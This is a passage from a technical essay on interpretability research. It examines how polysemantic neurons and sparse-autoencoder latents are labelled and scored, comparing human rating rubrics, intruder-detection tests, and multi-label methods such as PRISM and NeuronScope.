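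A second approach is to measure how close the triggers are in an embedding, a space in which a model places similar items near each other. Mu and Andreas did something like this for their language network when they let one operator stand for a word's five nearest neighbours. One neuron's formula begins with the neighbours of "couch" and then adds "inside", "home", "indoors" and "eating". Even with this operator, "inside" and "indoors" count as separate terms, although they mean nearly the same thing. The distances also depend on which embedding is used. "Cradle", "autobus" and "fire escape" are probably far apart in a word embedding, but photographs of their rails might be close together in an image embedding.

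The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometric version of this idea, in which a natural property covers a convex region, so anything between two of its members is also a member. The property "Socrates or Los Angeles" would fail this test because the feature doesn't fire on whatever lies between them. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* accepts convexity, at least locally, for properties that people can measure directly, but argues that it isn't enough to settle what is projectible.

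Researchers can also change a feature's activation and see how the output changes. Barez and colleagues build this into their definition of a polysemantic neuron, which requires that two distinct concepts both activate the neuron strongly and that changing those activations affects the behaviour associated with each concept. For the feature in the opening example, this might mean that raising its activation makes a model more likely to mention Plato in a passage about Athens and Hollywood in a passage about California.

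This test can mislead near the end of a network. The vision neurons that Mu and Andreas studied feed into the final classification through fixed weights, so a given level of activation pushes towards the same answers whatever caused it. One neuron detects both clean rooms and igloos, and it pushes towards "clean room" in either case. By this test, clean rooms and igloos would be one concept. Looking for a property they share gives less support for that conclusion, and Mu and Andreas present the neuron as an example of polysemanticity or a spurious correlation. The test is more informative in earlier layers, because later computation can combine the feature with other information and treat its triggers differently.

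The test closest to Goodman's idea is to predict a new trigger. The explainer writes a label with one trigger hidden, and the label is then checked to see whether it covers that trigger. If tennis courts are hidden, the explainer can still infer "sports fields" from the other items on neuron 106's list, and that label covers tennis courts. If Los Angeles is hidden, the explainer sees only Socrates and has no reason to expect a city in California. The label must also exclude similar inputs that don't activate the neuron, or a vague phrase such as "places and people" would always pass. Neuron 106's label would do worse on this part of the test, because "sports fields" wrongly predicts that the neuron fires on football fields.

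If the rails neuron detects vertical rails, it should fire on a picket fence but not on a cradle with solid sides. If the list of triggers is the better description, it should fire on the cradle but not the fence. A similar test could settle whether the clean-room neuron's triggers have something in common. If they share smooth white surfaces, for example, the neuron should also fire on a white-tiled bathroom.

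Prediction seems the best of these tests, because much of the reason people want a label is to predict activity on new inputs. It also replaces an argument about whether a list *sounds* unified with a test the list can fail. The result still depends on who makes the prediction, since a person and a language model may generalise differently from the same few triggers.

### Concepts that have no human word

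A network may also track something for which no language has a word. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics would face a similar problem with a feature that tracks entropy. It would seem to fire when things get warmer and also when two gases mix, so the obvious label would be "heating or mixing", while a physicist would just say "entropy". Barez and colleagues, whose definition of a concept allows for concepts without words, note that researchers have done little work on them.

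This possibility makes it harder to show that a feature is polysemantic. If any list of triggers might describe a single concept that nobody has named yet, no list could count as evidence that a feature represents two concepts. The claim that a hidden concept exists therefore needs evidence besides the list.

*Toy Models of Superposition (2022)* offers one possible source. It considers defining a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors, which appear in many vision models, would qualify even if nobody had named them. Mu and Andreas report a little evidence of this kind. Pasting an igloo into a picture changed the answer in only one of their networks, whereas colouring the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole changed the answer to "grotto" in many of them. They conclude that the igloo effect is an artefact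 of one model. This is only indirect evidence about whether the triggers belong together, because it concerns the networks' mistakes rather than their individual neurons.

Another definition, from Engels and colleagues, is based on how patterns occur in the data. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) summarises it, a feature is reducible if a transformation separates it into independent patterns, or shows it to be a mixture of patterns that never occur together. A mixture of Socrates and Los Angeles would come close to meeting the second condition, since few passages mention both. But patterns that never occur together can still belong to one concept. A word is never both "mormor" and "farmor", and tennis courts and baseball fields seldom appear in the same patch of an image.

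### Labels with exceptions

Some labels are long because they include exceptions. For example, a latent might fire on "words starting with S, except *short*". This can happen through feature absorption, in which a second latent fires on some of the inputs the first would be expected to cover, and the first does not fire on them. Barez and colleagues list feature absorption among the failure modes of SAEs.

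The sparsity penalty gives a reason for this. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{w}$ the direction for everything else about the word "short". Suppose that both have length 1 and are at right angles, and that the model's activation on "short" is $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{w}$. An SAE can reconstruct this in two ways:

$$\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{w} \;=\; 1\cdot\mathbf{s} + 1\cdot\mathbf{w} \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{w}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

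The first way uses two latents with a total activation of 2. The second uses one latent, whose direction combines the two, with an activation of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty. Because "short" always starts with S, the combined direction never adds S to a word that doesn't start with it. Training therefore favours a latent for "short" that also encodes its first letter, and the latent for S doesn't activate on that word.

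If the same thing happens with other common words, an accurate label for the S latent needs a long list of exceptions, but it still names only one concept. Leaving out the exceptions may barely reduce the label's accuracy. If they make up 2% of the words that start with S, the label "words starting with S" still has full recall and 98% precision. But exceptions make a rule harder for people. In the experiment by Nosofsky and colleagues, Type V is a simple rule with an exception in each category, and participants made the most errors on the exceptions.

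Exceptions need a limit, because they can also disguise a list. With enough exceptions, "proper names, except Napoleon, Paris, Plato ..." would cover only Socrates and Los Angeles. The main term should therefore predict most of the feature's behaviour without the exceptions, as "words starting with S" does, unlike "proper names".

Absorption also complicates the label of the other latent. "The word *short*" names a single trigger and describes exactly when that latent fires, but it doesn't indicate that the latent's direction contains both the word's first letter and its meaning. Increasing the latent's activation could therefore affect the model's behaviour in two ways.

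## What human raters are asked, and tests that use no label

Researchers often decide whether a feature is interpretable by showing people examples where it fires and asking for their verdicts. For a feature with several triggers, the verdict depends on what the raters are asked. The feature that fires on Socrates and Los Angeles fails if raters have to find a single theme, but it can pass if they only have to find an explanation.

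### What the rubrics require

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested an activation function that lets the large activations in a layer suppress the small ones, which they hoped would lead a language model to give each concept its own neuron. Three of the researchers judged 660 neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages in which it fired strongly. They marked it interpretable if "a single rule or category", such as the word "apple" or any phrase relating to music, explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. The new function raised the share of neurons marked interpretable from about 35% to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers.

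Bricken and colleagues used a points scale instead of a yes-or-no verdict. One of them scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from 11 evenly spaced ranges of activation. For each feature, he wrote an interpretation, then gave up to 3 points for his confidence in it, 5 for how well the highlighted tokens fitted it, 3 for how well it matched the output tokens that the feature makes more likely, and 3 for how specific it was. One further point is available only when some of the output tokens don't fit, so the maximum is still 14. The researchers considered features above 8 quite interpretable, but described this cut-off as very subjective. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

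In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues compared a new type of SAE with the standard one. Five raters judged latents from one language model and seven raters judged latents from another, for a total of 342 latents. They answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each latent's behaviour had an explanation, particularly on the examples that activated it most. Three months later, in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues used a similar set-up to compare three types of SAE. Five raters judged whether each of 405 latents was "mostly monosemantic".

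Two later studies changed the task. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) dropped the label and had judges pick out a passage that didn't belong. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) kept the label but replaced the human rater with a language model, which had to rank three passages by how strongly the latent fires on them.

| Study | What the judge saw | What the judge had to do | Is "A or B" acceptable? | How much had to fit |
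|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | About 20 passages with strong firings | Find a single rule or category | Only if the rater sees one rule in it | 80% of the strongest firings |
| Bricken and colleagues | Passages from 11 activation ranges, and the output tokens the feature promotes | Score an interpretation for confidence, fit and specificity | Not excluded | No minimum, but better fit earned more points |
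| Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues | A page of activation data for each latent | Decide whether there is an explanation | Not excluded | No stated share |
| Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues | Summary data and passages from the full activation range | Decide whether the latent is mostly monosemantic | Not if A and B are unrelated | "Mostly" |
| Paulo and Belrose | Four firing passages and one other | Find the one that doesn't belong | No label | No stated share |
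| Zhang and Wang | A label and three passages | Rank the passages by activation | Yes | The whole ranking had to be correct |

None of these procedures scores the length of a label. The specificity item Bricken and colleagues used comes closest, but a long list can be very specific.

Raters in the two 2024 studies could give opposite verdicts on the same latent. A rater who noticed both Socrates and Los Angeles could honestly say that there was an explanation and also that the latent was not mostly monosemantic. This doesn't matter much for comparisons within each study, because raters answered the same question about every type of SAE. Neither study found a clear difference in interpretability between the types. It does matter if someone compares the share of "Yes" answers between the two studies.

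A rubric that sounds strict can also leave raters to decide what counts as a category. Elhage and colleagues ruled out lists that don't form a category, but their instructions didn't say how to tell which ones do. They describe a seemingly interpretable neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially before parts of the body. Its label is a list of two words, but most people would accept it as a single category.

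Raters disagreed in practice too. One of the three annotators in that study marked only about 20% of the ordinary model's neurons as interpretable, while the other two marked about 40%. The stricter annotator was less willing to ignore small activations. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues also found weak statistical evidence that their raters judged differently from one another, although the raters had seen different mixtures of features.

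### One feature under two rubrics

Suppose half of a feature's strong firings are on Socrates and half are on Los Angeles. An annotator who applies the 80% rule to 20 passages needs at least 16 of them to share a theme. If the passages are a random sample of the strong firings, the chance that either trigger accounts for 16 or more is about 1%. The annotator would almost certainly mark the feature as not interpretable.

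The points rubric gives the opposite result. A rater who writes "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" could be fully confident in that label and find that it fits every highlighted token and the promoted output tokens. Those answers total 11 points, which is above the cutoff of 8. The specificity item could add three more, because both alternatives are narrow, but the feature would count as interpretable even if the rater disliked the list and gave it no points for specificity.

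A feature is more likely to pass the 80% rule when one trigger is more common than the other. If 80% of the strong firings are on Socrates, the chance of seeing at least 16 such passages is about 63%. The feature then usually passes with the label "mentions of Socrates", and the rule permits the annotator to ignore Los Angeles.

The 20-passage test is even more forgiving if Socrates always produces the stronger activations, because all 20 passages are then about Socrates. Under the points rubric, the rater also sees passages with weaker activations, where the label "mentions of Socrates" no longer fits. Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range of activations because they had noticed that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic from their top examples. Elhage and colleagues later added a similar warning to their study. They had hoped that neurons that look monosemantic when firing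 strongly would usually be monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them less optimistic.

The 80% rule can hide a second trigger. The annotators also saw few passages that fit the proposed pattern but didn't activate the neuron, so they could miss that a label was too broad. For example, a neuron that responded to only some phrases about music could pass as a detector for all of them.

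### Explanation length and human performance

One argument for penalising long labels in a rubric is that they are harder to use. Isaac Lage and colleagues published relevant experiments in 2019, in which participants used written if-then rules to work out what a machine would recommend, check a recommendation, or say whether a change in the input would affect it. The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined terms, and how often terms recurred. Greater complexity mainly slowed responses and had less effect on accuracy. New terms slowed people down more than repetition did.

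These tasks resemble reading a feature label more than the experiments on Boolean concepts do, because participants already had the rule. If the results carry over, adding "or Los Angeles" to a label should slow the reader down a little but cause few mistakes. Replacing the list with "socrangeles" could make things worse, because the reader would have to remember what the new word means.

It is less clear how large these effects would be for features. Checking a label against a real passage means reading the passage, which may take much longer than considering one more alternative. The effects might also be quite different for a label with fifty alternatives than for the rules in the experiments. Even a label that is easy to use may not name one concept, since most people could apply "Socrates or Los Angeles" quickly and correctly.

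Zhang and Wang ran a related check with language models. They ranked the latents in each SAE by dominance, the average share of the total activation that a latent contributes. Judges ordered all three passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. Dominant latents may have done worse because they have more triggers than a short label can describe. But when the researchers asked for longer explanations on 28 SAEs, the dominant latents still did worse on average, so label length is probably not the whole reason.

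### Tests without a label

Paulo and Belrose object to the assumption that an interpretable latent must have a meaning that people can state briefly. They call a latent interpretable if a person can intuitively understand it well enough to tell firing examples from non-firing ones. They also point out that a label-based score depends on both how interpretable the latent is and how well someone labelled it.

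Their main test is intruder detection, adapted from a 2009 experiment in which people looked for the word that didn't belong to a topic. The judge sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the latent, all from the same tenth (decile) of its activation range. The fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. Highlighting marks the tokens that activate the latent in the four passages and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. The latent's score is the judge's accuracy at picking the intruder, averaged over deciles. Guessing gives 20%.

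The two researchers did the task themselves for 56 latents from a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% in the highest deciles. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the same task, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the correlation between the two people was 0.87. These figures suggest that people can agree about which latents are interpretable without writing labels, although both people had designed the test.

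Vision researchers have used a similar task from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. Paulo and Belrose describe how Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues showed people two images and asked them to pick the one that strongly activated a given part of a network. Participants typically also see reference images as a guide, and guessing is right 50% of the time. For the neuron that detects vertical rails, someone could look at a cradle and a fire escape and then correctly choose a picket fence without thinking of the word "rails".

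### What mixed triggers do to the scores

A mixture of triggers should make intruders harder to find, because a passage about the less common trigger also looks out of place. The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that a share $p$ of the passages in a decile mention Socrates, and that the others mention Los Angeles. An ideal judge groups the five passages by topic. If all four firing passages have the same trigger, the intruder is obvious. If there are two of each, the intruder is the only passage without a partner. The judge only has trouble when the split is three to one, because two passages then have no partner and the judge has to guess between them. This gives

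$$\text{accuracy} = 1-\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4p(1-p)\big[p^2+(1-p)^2\big]$$

A judge of this kind scores at least 75% on any feature with two clear triggers, and scores lowest when the triggers are equally common. That minimum is higher than the average human score of 65%. Paulo and Belrose sort scores into five bands, and 75% falls in the second highest.

The same reasoning applies to longer lists, where the judge guesses among all the passages that have no partner. For the task with two images, suppose the participant sees four reference images of strong activation, recognises any trigger that appears among them, and otherwise guesses. The expected scores are then as follows.

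| Equally common, unrelated triggers | Intruder detection (chance 20%) | Two images, four references (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 97% |
| 3 | 56% | 90% |
| 5 | 40% | 80% |
| 50 | 22% | 54% |

Both scores fall as the list of triggers grows, even though nobody counts the words in a label. But the task with two images barely penalises a short list, because the reference images serve as a list in picture form and a participant can match a new image to any one of them. Intruder detection is stricter because the judge has to decide which differences between the passages matter.

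The scores also treat related triggers differently from unrelated ones. Suppose a latent fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and three of the four passages shown to the judge contain one of these words while the fourth contains the other. This split doesn't lower the score, because the judge can see that all four passages belong together. The penalty depends on whether the judge recognises the connection, which is much closer to what people mean by "one concept" than a count of the alternatives.

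These percentages assume an ideal judge, so a score alone can't establish how many triggers a latent has. A latent with a single subtle trigger could also score 56%. Real judges may score above the table's percentages on mixed features, because the random highlighting can reveal the intruder. If the highlighted words are "Los Angeles" in one passage and "of the" in another, a judge might guess which is the intruder without seeing any connection between the other passages.

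Paulo and Belrose also tried a cheaper test with no language model as judge. A small embedding model turns each passage into a vector, and the researchers measure how much more similar a firing passage is to other firing passages than to non-firing ones:

$$\Delta_+ = \text{mean similarity to firing passages} - \text{mean similarity to non-firing passages}$$

If two passages with the same trigger have similarity $s$ and all other pairs have similarity $c$, the expected value of $\Delta_+$ is $[p^2+(1-p)^2](s-c)$, so two equally common triggers halve it. In practice the method was not sensitive enough to be very useful. It did little better than chance outside the highest decile, and its correlation with the human intruder scores was only 0.48. The researchers suspect that the embedding represents the whole passage and gives too little weight to the tokens on which the latent fires.

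### Where the tests fail

If one trigger dominates, the judge rarely sees the other. With 95% of the passages about Socrates, the formula gives an accuracy of 91%, close to what a feature with one trigger would get. Zhang and Wang, who came up with the Socrates and Los Angeles example, used it to show a similar problem with testing labels. If the feature fires on about 0.01% of tokens and a researcher tests its label on randomly chosen text, the sample will probably contain neither trigger. A label that mentions only Socrates then appears perfectly accurate, because the judge can say "does not fire" every time. Their test avoids this by always including one passage each with low, medium and high activation.

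Intruder detection can also miss a second trigger if the feature responds to it more weakly, because all four firing passages in a question come from the same decile of activation strength. If Socrates passages fill the upper five deciles and Los Angeles passages the lower five, the judge never sees both in the same question, and the feature can score 100%. Averaging over deciles doesn't help, since each decile looks coherent on its own.

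Paulo and Belrose ran a second version of the test that could catch this. All five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different decile. If a latent simply switches on for one concept, accuracy should be near chance. The judge, the language model Llama 3.1 70B, identified the intruder 51% of the time when it came from the lowest decile and the other passages came from the highest. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the latents are not both monosemantic and simply on or off. But a latent could also track one concept by degree, for example by firing more strongly on angrier text, so the result doesn't show that most of the latents have two triggers.

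In the reverse arrangement, with the intruder from a high decile and the others from a low one, accuracy fell to about 13%, which is below chance. If a feature activated strongly on Socrates and weakly on Los Angeles, the intruder should be easy to spot in both arrangements, so features that split this cleanly are probably not typical. The weakly activating passages may have been so varied that one of them often looked more out of place than the intruder did.

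Repetition may also help human judges more than language models. The model answered each question with no memory of the others, while the human judges typically saw 10 to 20 questions about the same latent. The order was shuffled to limit what they could remember, but someone who had already seen Los Angeles several times might learn to accept it as a trigger. Judges could then score well by memorising a list of triggers. This may partly explain why people scored most latents higher than the model did.

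A feature can also fail because its triggers share a property that the judge doesn't recognise. A feature for entropy would seem to have two triggers to a judge who knows no thermodynamics, so it could score 75%, like the feature for Socrates and Los Angeles. Removing the label helps only when people can sense a connection that they can't name.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because the result depends on the choice of intruder. Bricken and colleagues' latent for base64 text fires only on strings that decode to ordinary characters. If the intruder is a recipe, anyone can pick it out from four base64 strings, so the latent gets a perfect score even from a judge who doesn't know which base64 strings activate it. The same judge would have to guess if the intruder were a base64 string that decodes to something else. To test whether someone knows when a feature fires, researchers would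 need intruders that closely resemble the text that activates it.

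## Counting concepts instead of words

To avoid the problems of a single label, some researchers give a feature several labels, each meant to name one concept, and measure how many there are or how much they differ. The feature for Socrates and Los Angeles would then have two short labels. Nobody would need to decide how long a label may be, but someone would still have to decide where one concept ends and the next begins.

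### One label for each cluster of texts

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* proposes a method, PRISM, that gives every feature five labels and then checks how similar they are. It has five steps:

1. PRISM runs web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens and averages the feature's activation over each excerpt. It takes 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1% of these averages.
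2. An embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, divides the vectors into five clusters.
3. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and writes a short label for what they share.
4. Gemini writes ten new texts that contain the concept in each label. The label's score (AUC) is the probability that one of these texts activates the feature more than a text from a control set of 1,000.
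5. The embedding model turns the five labels into vectors $\mathbf{e}_1,\dots,\mathbf{e}_5$. The polysemanticity score is their average cosine similarity over all ten pairs:

$$\text{polysemanticity score} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j}\frac{\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{e}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_j\rVert}$$

Despite the name, a high polysemanticity score means that the labels are alike and the feature is probably monosemantic. OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

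Two features with the same number of triggers can have different scores, because the score depends on how the clusters are split between the triggers. Suppose two labels about the same trigger have a similarity of 0.8 and two labels about different triggers have a similarity of 0.2. If two of the five clusters are about Socrates and three are about Los Angeles, six of the ten pairs are mixed and the score is 0.44. If the Los Angeles texts are more varied and take up four of the five clusters, only four pairs are mixed and the score is 0.56.

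The clusters also group excerpts by their overall content, which may have little to do with what activates the feature. One latent in GPT-2 Small received the labels "A person's name containing 'ib'" and "International Business Machines (a technology company) and cystic fibrosis", among others. The letters "ib" appear in both "IBM" and "fibrosis", so the latent may simply respond to those letters in several kinds of text.

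A cluster's label can have the opposite fault and cover too much. Gemini's instructions are to look for an overarching concept and not to list the highlighted words, but some of its labels are lists anyway. Counting labels would treat each list as one concept, even though one label for a GPT-2 XL neuron includes the health benefits of avocado, colour testing tools, teriyaki chicken wings and the identification of reptile parasites.

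### Five attempts against one

The PRISM researchers tested about 60 features from each of four language models, using neurons in two of the models and SAE latents in the other two. They compared PRISM with five methods that write one label per feature. GPT-Explain uses the labels from Bills and colleagues. Transluce-Explain and Neuronpedia are later collections of automatic labels. Output-Centric also considers how a feature affects the model's output. MaxAct applies PRISM's prompt to the five texts that activate the feature most. The table shows the average AUC, where 0.5 is chance level.

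| | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small latents | Gemma Scope latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method with one label | 0.64 (GPT-Explain) | 0.59 (Transluce-Explain) | 0.57 (Output-Centric) | 0.62 (Neuronpedia) |
| PRISM (mean) | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| PRISM (max) | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

PRISM (max) is the score of each feature's best label out of five, and the researchers base their claim of greater accuracy on it. But the other methods give each feature only one label, so PRISM has more chances to score well.

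Taking the best of several labels raises the score even when the labels are useless. Each label's score depends on only ten generated texts. If those texts activate the feature no more than the control texts do, the score has a standard error of about 0.09, and the best of five such scores averages about 0.61. The researchers saw a similar effect when they gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that PRISM had written for other neurons. The average score was 0.52, but the best of five averaged 0.65. Labels written from random text reached 0.68. Both are slightly above the 0.64 that GPT-Explain scored with a single real label, so about 0.65 is a better baseline for PRISM's 0.85. PRISM's score is still clearly higher, which shows that many of the best labels do describe their neurons.

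The second measure in the benchmark is the share of features that activate more, on average, on the generated texts than on the control texts. This test is even easier to pass with five attempts. On GPT-2 XL, the share was 92% for PRISM (max) and 65% for GPT-Explain. But if every label had an independent 50% chance of passing, at least one of five would pass for 97% of features.

A fairer comparison comes from *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* itself, in an experiment that varied the number of clusters on GPT-2 XL:

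| Clusters | Best label | Average label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

With one cluster, PRISM produces one label and scores 0.75. About half of its lead over GPT-Explain therefore remains when each method is limited to one label, although the confidence intervals overlap (0.66–0.83 and 0.56–0.73). This remaining lead can't come from describing several concepts. It may come from a newer explainer, or from PRISM choosing its texts by average activation over a whole excerpt, which the test also measures. Bills and colleagues instead wrote their labels to predict activations token by token.

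PRISM (mean), which gives the accuracy of a typical label, only roughly equals GPT-Explain on GPT-2 XL and falls below the best single label on the other three models. Reporting PRISM (max) is reasonable if a user can also score the five labels and discard the bad ones, but the user would then need a fresh set of generated texts to measure how good the remaining labels are.

Neither version of the score measures whether several labels cover more of a feature than one. PRISM adapts its scoring from CoSy, so it also misses any trigger that a label leaves out. If a feature already has the label "mentions of Socrates", adding a second accurate one, "mentions of Los Angeles", would barely change the maximum or the mean. One could measure the benefit of the extra label by joining the labels with "or" and computing a detection score for the whole list on new passages.

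### Neurons and latents

PRISM (max) scores 0.85 and 0.71 on neurons but only 0.57 and 0.54 on latents. The researchers conclude that neurons yield more reliable interpretations than latents, which is the reverse of what Bricken and colleagues found with their points rubric. But the neurons and latents come from different models, so the benchmark does not compare the two within one model.

The test may also be badly suited to latents, since the single-label methods do poorly on them too, with no average above 0.62. On GPT-2 Small, only 13% of PRISM's labels produced texts that activated the latent more than the control texts on average, yet the mean AUC was 0.51. This is probably because the latents were inactive on most texts of both kinds, which left many ties. A latent that activates on one specific phrase can easily stay inactive on ten generated texts about the right topic, and averaging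 over hundreds of tokens dilutes any activation that does occur.

The polysemanticity scores support the opposite conclusion, since the labels for Gemma Scope latents were the most similar to one another. This fits the usual view that latents are cleaner than neurons, but it is weak evidence because the same labels had an average AUC of 0.43, which is below chance. The score doesn't account for accuracy, so five similar but wrong labels would make a feature look monosemantic.

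### Splitting the explanation instead of the texts

*NeuronScope* starts with a broad explanation and divides it up. GPT-4o reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and writes raw explanations that keep every plausible trigger. It then splits them into separate conditions, each a sentence beginning "This neuron activates when ...". An embedding model turns the sentences into vectors, and the HDBSCAN algorithm groups nearby vectors. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters from the data. The sentence nearest the centre of each cluster becomes a label, which GPT-4o rewrites for up to five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o writes eight candidates, and the pipeline keeps the one with the best simulation score.

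The experiments covered the 200 neurons that fired most often in each of four layers of three models. Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B averaged 4.5 to 5.5 labels, while those in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B averaged 2.2 to 2.5. Rewriting raised the average correlation by about 0.05 in Llama and by 0.06 to 0.10 in the other two models. In layer 18 of Gemma, it rose from 0.52 to 0.62.

The baseline for these gains is NeuronScope without the rewriting step. Both versions have the same number of labels, so the gains show that rewriting helps, but not that several labels predict a neuron better than one. The paper compares NeuronScope with an earlier single-label method only by printing the two sets of labels side by side. Some of the gain may also come from choosing a candidate that scored well by chance, since there are up to 40 to choose from and the paper doesn't mention separate test passages for the final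 score.

NeuronScope's examples show how loosely the number of labels tracks the number of concepts. An earlier method had labelled neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama as firing on certain American cities, often near a mention of a university. Its examples included Corvallis, Pullman, Stillwater and Rolla. NeuronScope gives this neuron three labels, which in short form are:

- the token "Rolla"
- towns linked to notable institutions, events or characteristics
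- any town or city in the world

Every input that fits one of the first two labels also fits the last, except uses of "Rolla" that don't refer to the town. The three labels joined by "or" therefore mean little more than "any town or city". The earlier label suggests a single narrower concept, such as American university towns.

Neuron 8893 in the same layer has six final labels, all about programming, and several are versions of one idea. One concerns the "#" that starts a Python comment, and another concerns the first character of a comment line, which in Python is the same character. Two others describe faulty code and unfinished code. One raw explanation was that the neuron fires on words such as "Calculate" and "Compute". This condition was the least like the others, and the pipeline left it out of the final labels.

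### Competing hypotheses

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe a system that treats labels as competing hypotheses. For each hypothesis, a language model writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that shouldn't. The system runs the texts through the model under study and ranks the hypotheses on seven measures, including a detection score, the size of the difference in activation, and a language model's rating of how well the hypothesis fits the feature's top examples. The language model then revises the hypotheses based on where they failed.

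The system flags a feature as polysemantic when at least two hypotheses have good enough ranks and ratings, a judge model classifies them as distinct in meaning, and neither dominates the other. One hypothesis dominates another if it ranks at least as well on every measure and better on at least one.

For example, the hypothesis "coding snippets and equations" ranked first for one latent, and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" ranked second. Both had perfect detection scores. The coding hypothesis produced a far larger difference in activation, but the medical one was rated a better fit, so neither dominated and the system flagged the latent.

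The dominance condition excludes very little. If two hypotheses were equally good and the seven measures were independent, one would beat the other on all seven only 1.6% of the time. The measures are probably correlated, so the real figure should be higher. But the system's example of a monosemantic latent also has two leading hypotheses, neither of which dominates. Both describe informal French in discussions of technology, so the system doesn't flag the latent. In practice, the flag depends mostly on whether the judge model classifies two hypotheses as having the same meaning.

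Two hypotheses can also remain because there is too little evidence to reject one of them. The medical texts activated the latent somewhat more than their controls did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.064). The latent might respond to both code and medicine, which would make it polysemantic, or the medical hypothesis might be wrong.

The main result has the same weakness as PRISM's. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that one of the revised hypotheses beat the original label for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But each original label competed against up to four revised hypotheses. If there were four and all were only as good as the original, one of them would still come first 80% of the time.

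### Dogs, cats and horses

Suppose a feature fires on mentions of dogs, cats and horses. An embedding model might give "dogs" and "cats" a similarity of 0.8, and each a similarity of 0.6 with "horses". If a researcher merges labels whose similarity is above 0.9, the feature has three concepts. A threshold of 0.7 gives two (pets and horses), and a threshold of 0.5 gives one (domestic animals). Another embedding model could give different counts at the same thresholds. The researcher could also get more than three concepts by splitting "dogs" into breeds. A similar problem arises with SAEs when a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones.

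PRISM avoids choosing a threshold by always making five clusters. A feature that responds to dogs, cats and horses would still get five, perhaps with separate clusters for veterinary advice and horse racing, and the embedding model would determine how similar the clusters' labels looked. The researchers chose five to balance detail and readability, and they acknowledge that a fixed number can't guarantee that the labels cover all of a feature's main concepts. They report how changing the number affects the accuracy of the labels, but not how it affects the polysemanticity score.

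In NeuronScope, the count depends partly on how GPT-4o words its explanation. "This neuron activates when the text mentions domestic animals" gives one condition, while separate sentences about three animals give three. The minimum cluster size is two, so a single sentence about horses couldn't form a cluster, but two paraphrases of it could. The paper doesn't report how the number of labels changes with the embedding model or the minimum cluster size.

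The flag used by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando depends on whether the judge model classifies "dogs" and "cats" as distinct hypotheses. A broader hypothesis, such as "domestic animals", may outrank both, though the narrower ones could still score higher on some measures. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando don't test how often the flag changes with a different judge or different thresholds.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando do test a different part of their system, which finds features for a topic by clustering prompts according to the latents they activate, on data with a known number of categories. Given prompts in 17 languages, it produced between 185 and 396 clusters, depending on the settings. They call the clustering robust because one measure of agreement with the true languages changed by less than 13%. But the number of clusters more than doubled, and even the lowest count was about eleven times the number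 of languages. Some of the extra clusters may reflect real differences within a language, such as topic or style, but nobody could have worked out from the clusters alone that there were 17 languages.

Their search for neurons shows that the system can miss relevant neurons when the categories are too narrow. They applied it to a small model trained on Python code, in which other researchers had already identified four neurons that help close strings. It found two of the four. One that it missed fires on both single and double quotation marks. The system looks for neurons that distinguish between categories of prompt, and single and double quotes were separate categories, so it didn't pick out a neuron that responds to both.

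The PRISM researchers also compared their polysemanticity scores with human judgement. Seven people from outside the project labelled the five clusters of each of eight features and rated how similar their labels were. Their ratings broadly agreed with PRISM's scores. They gave 0.40 to one latent that PRISM scored at 0.30, and 0.80 and 0.90 to two Gemma Scope latents with high PRISM scores. This supports using the embedding to judge similarity, at least for these eight features. It can't show that five was the right number of clusters, because the participants were given the five clusters that k-means had produced.

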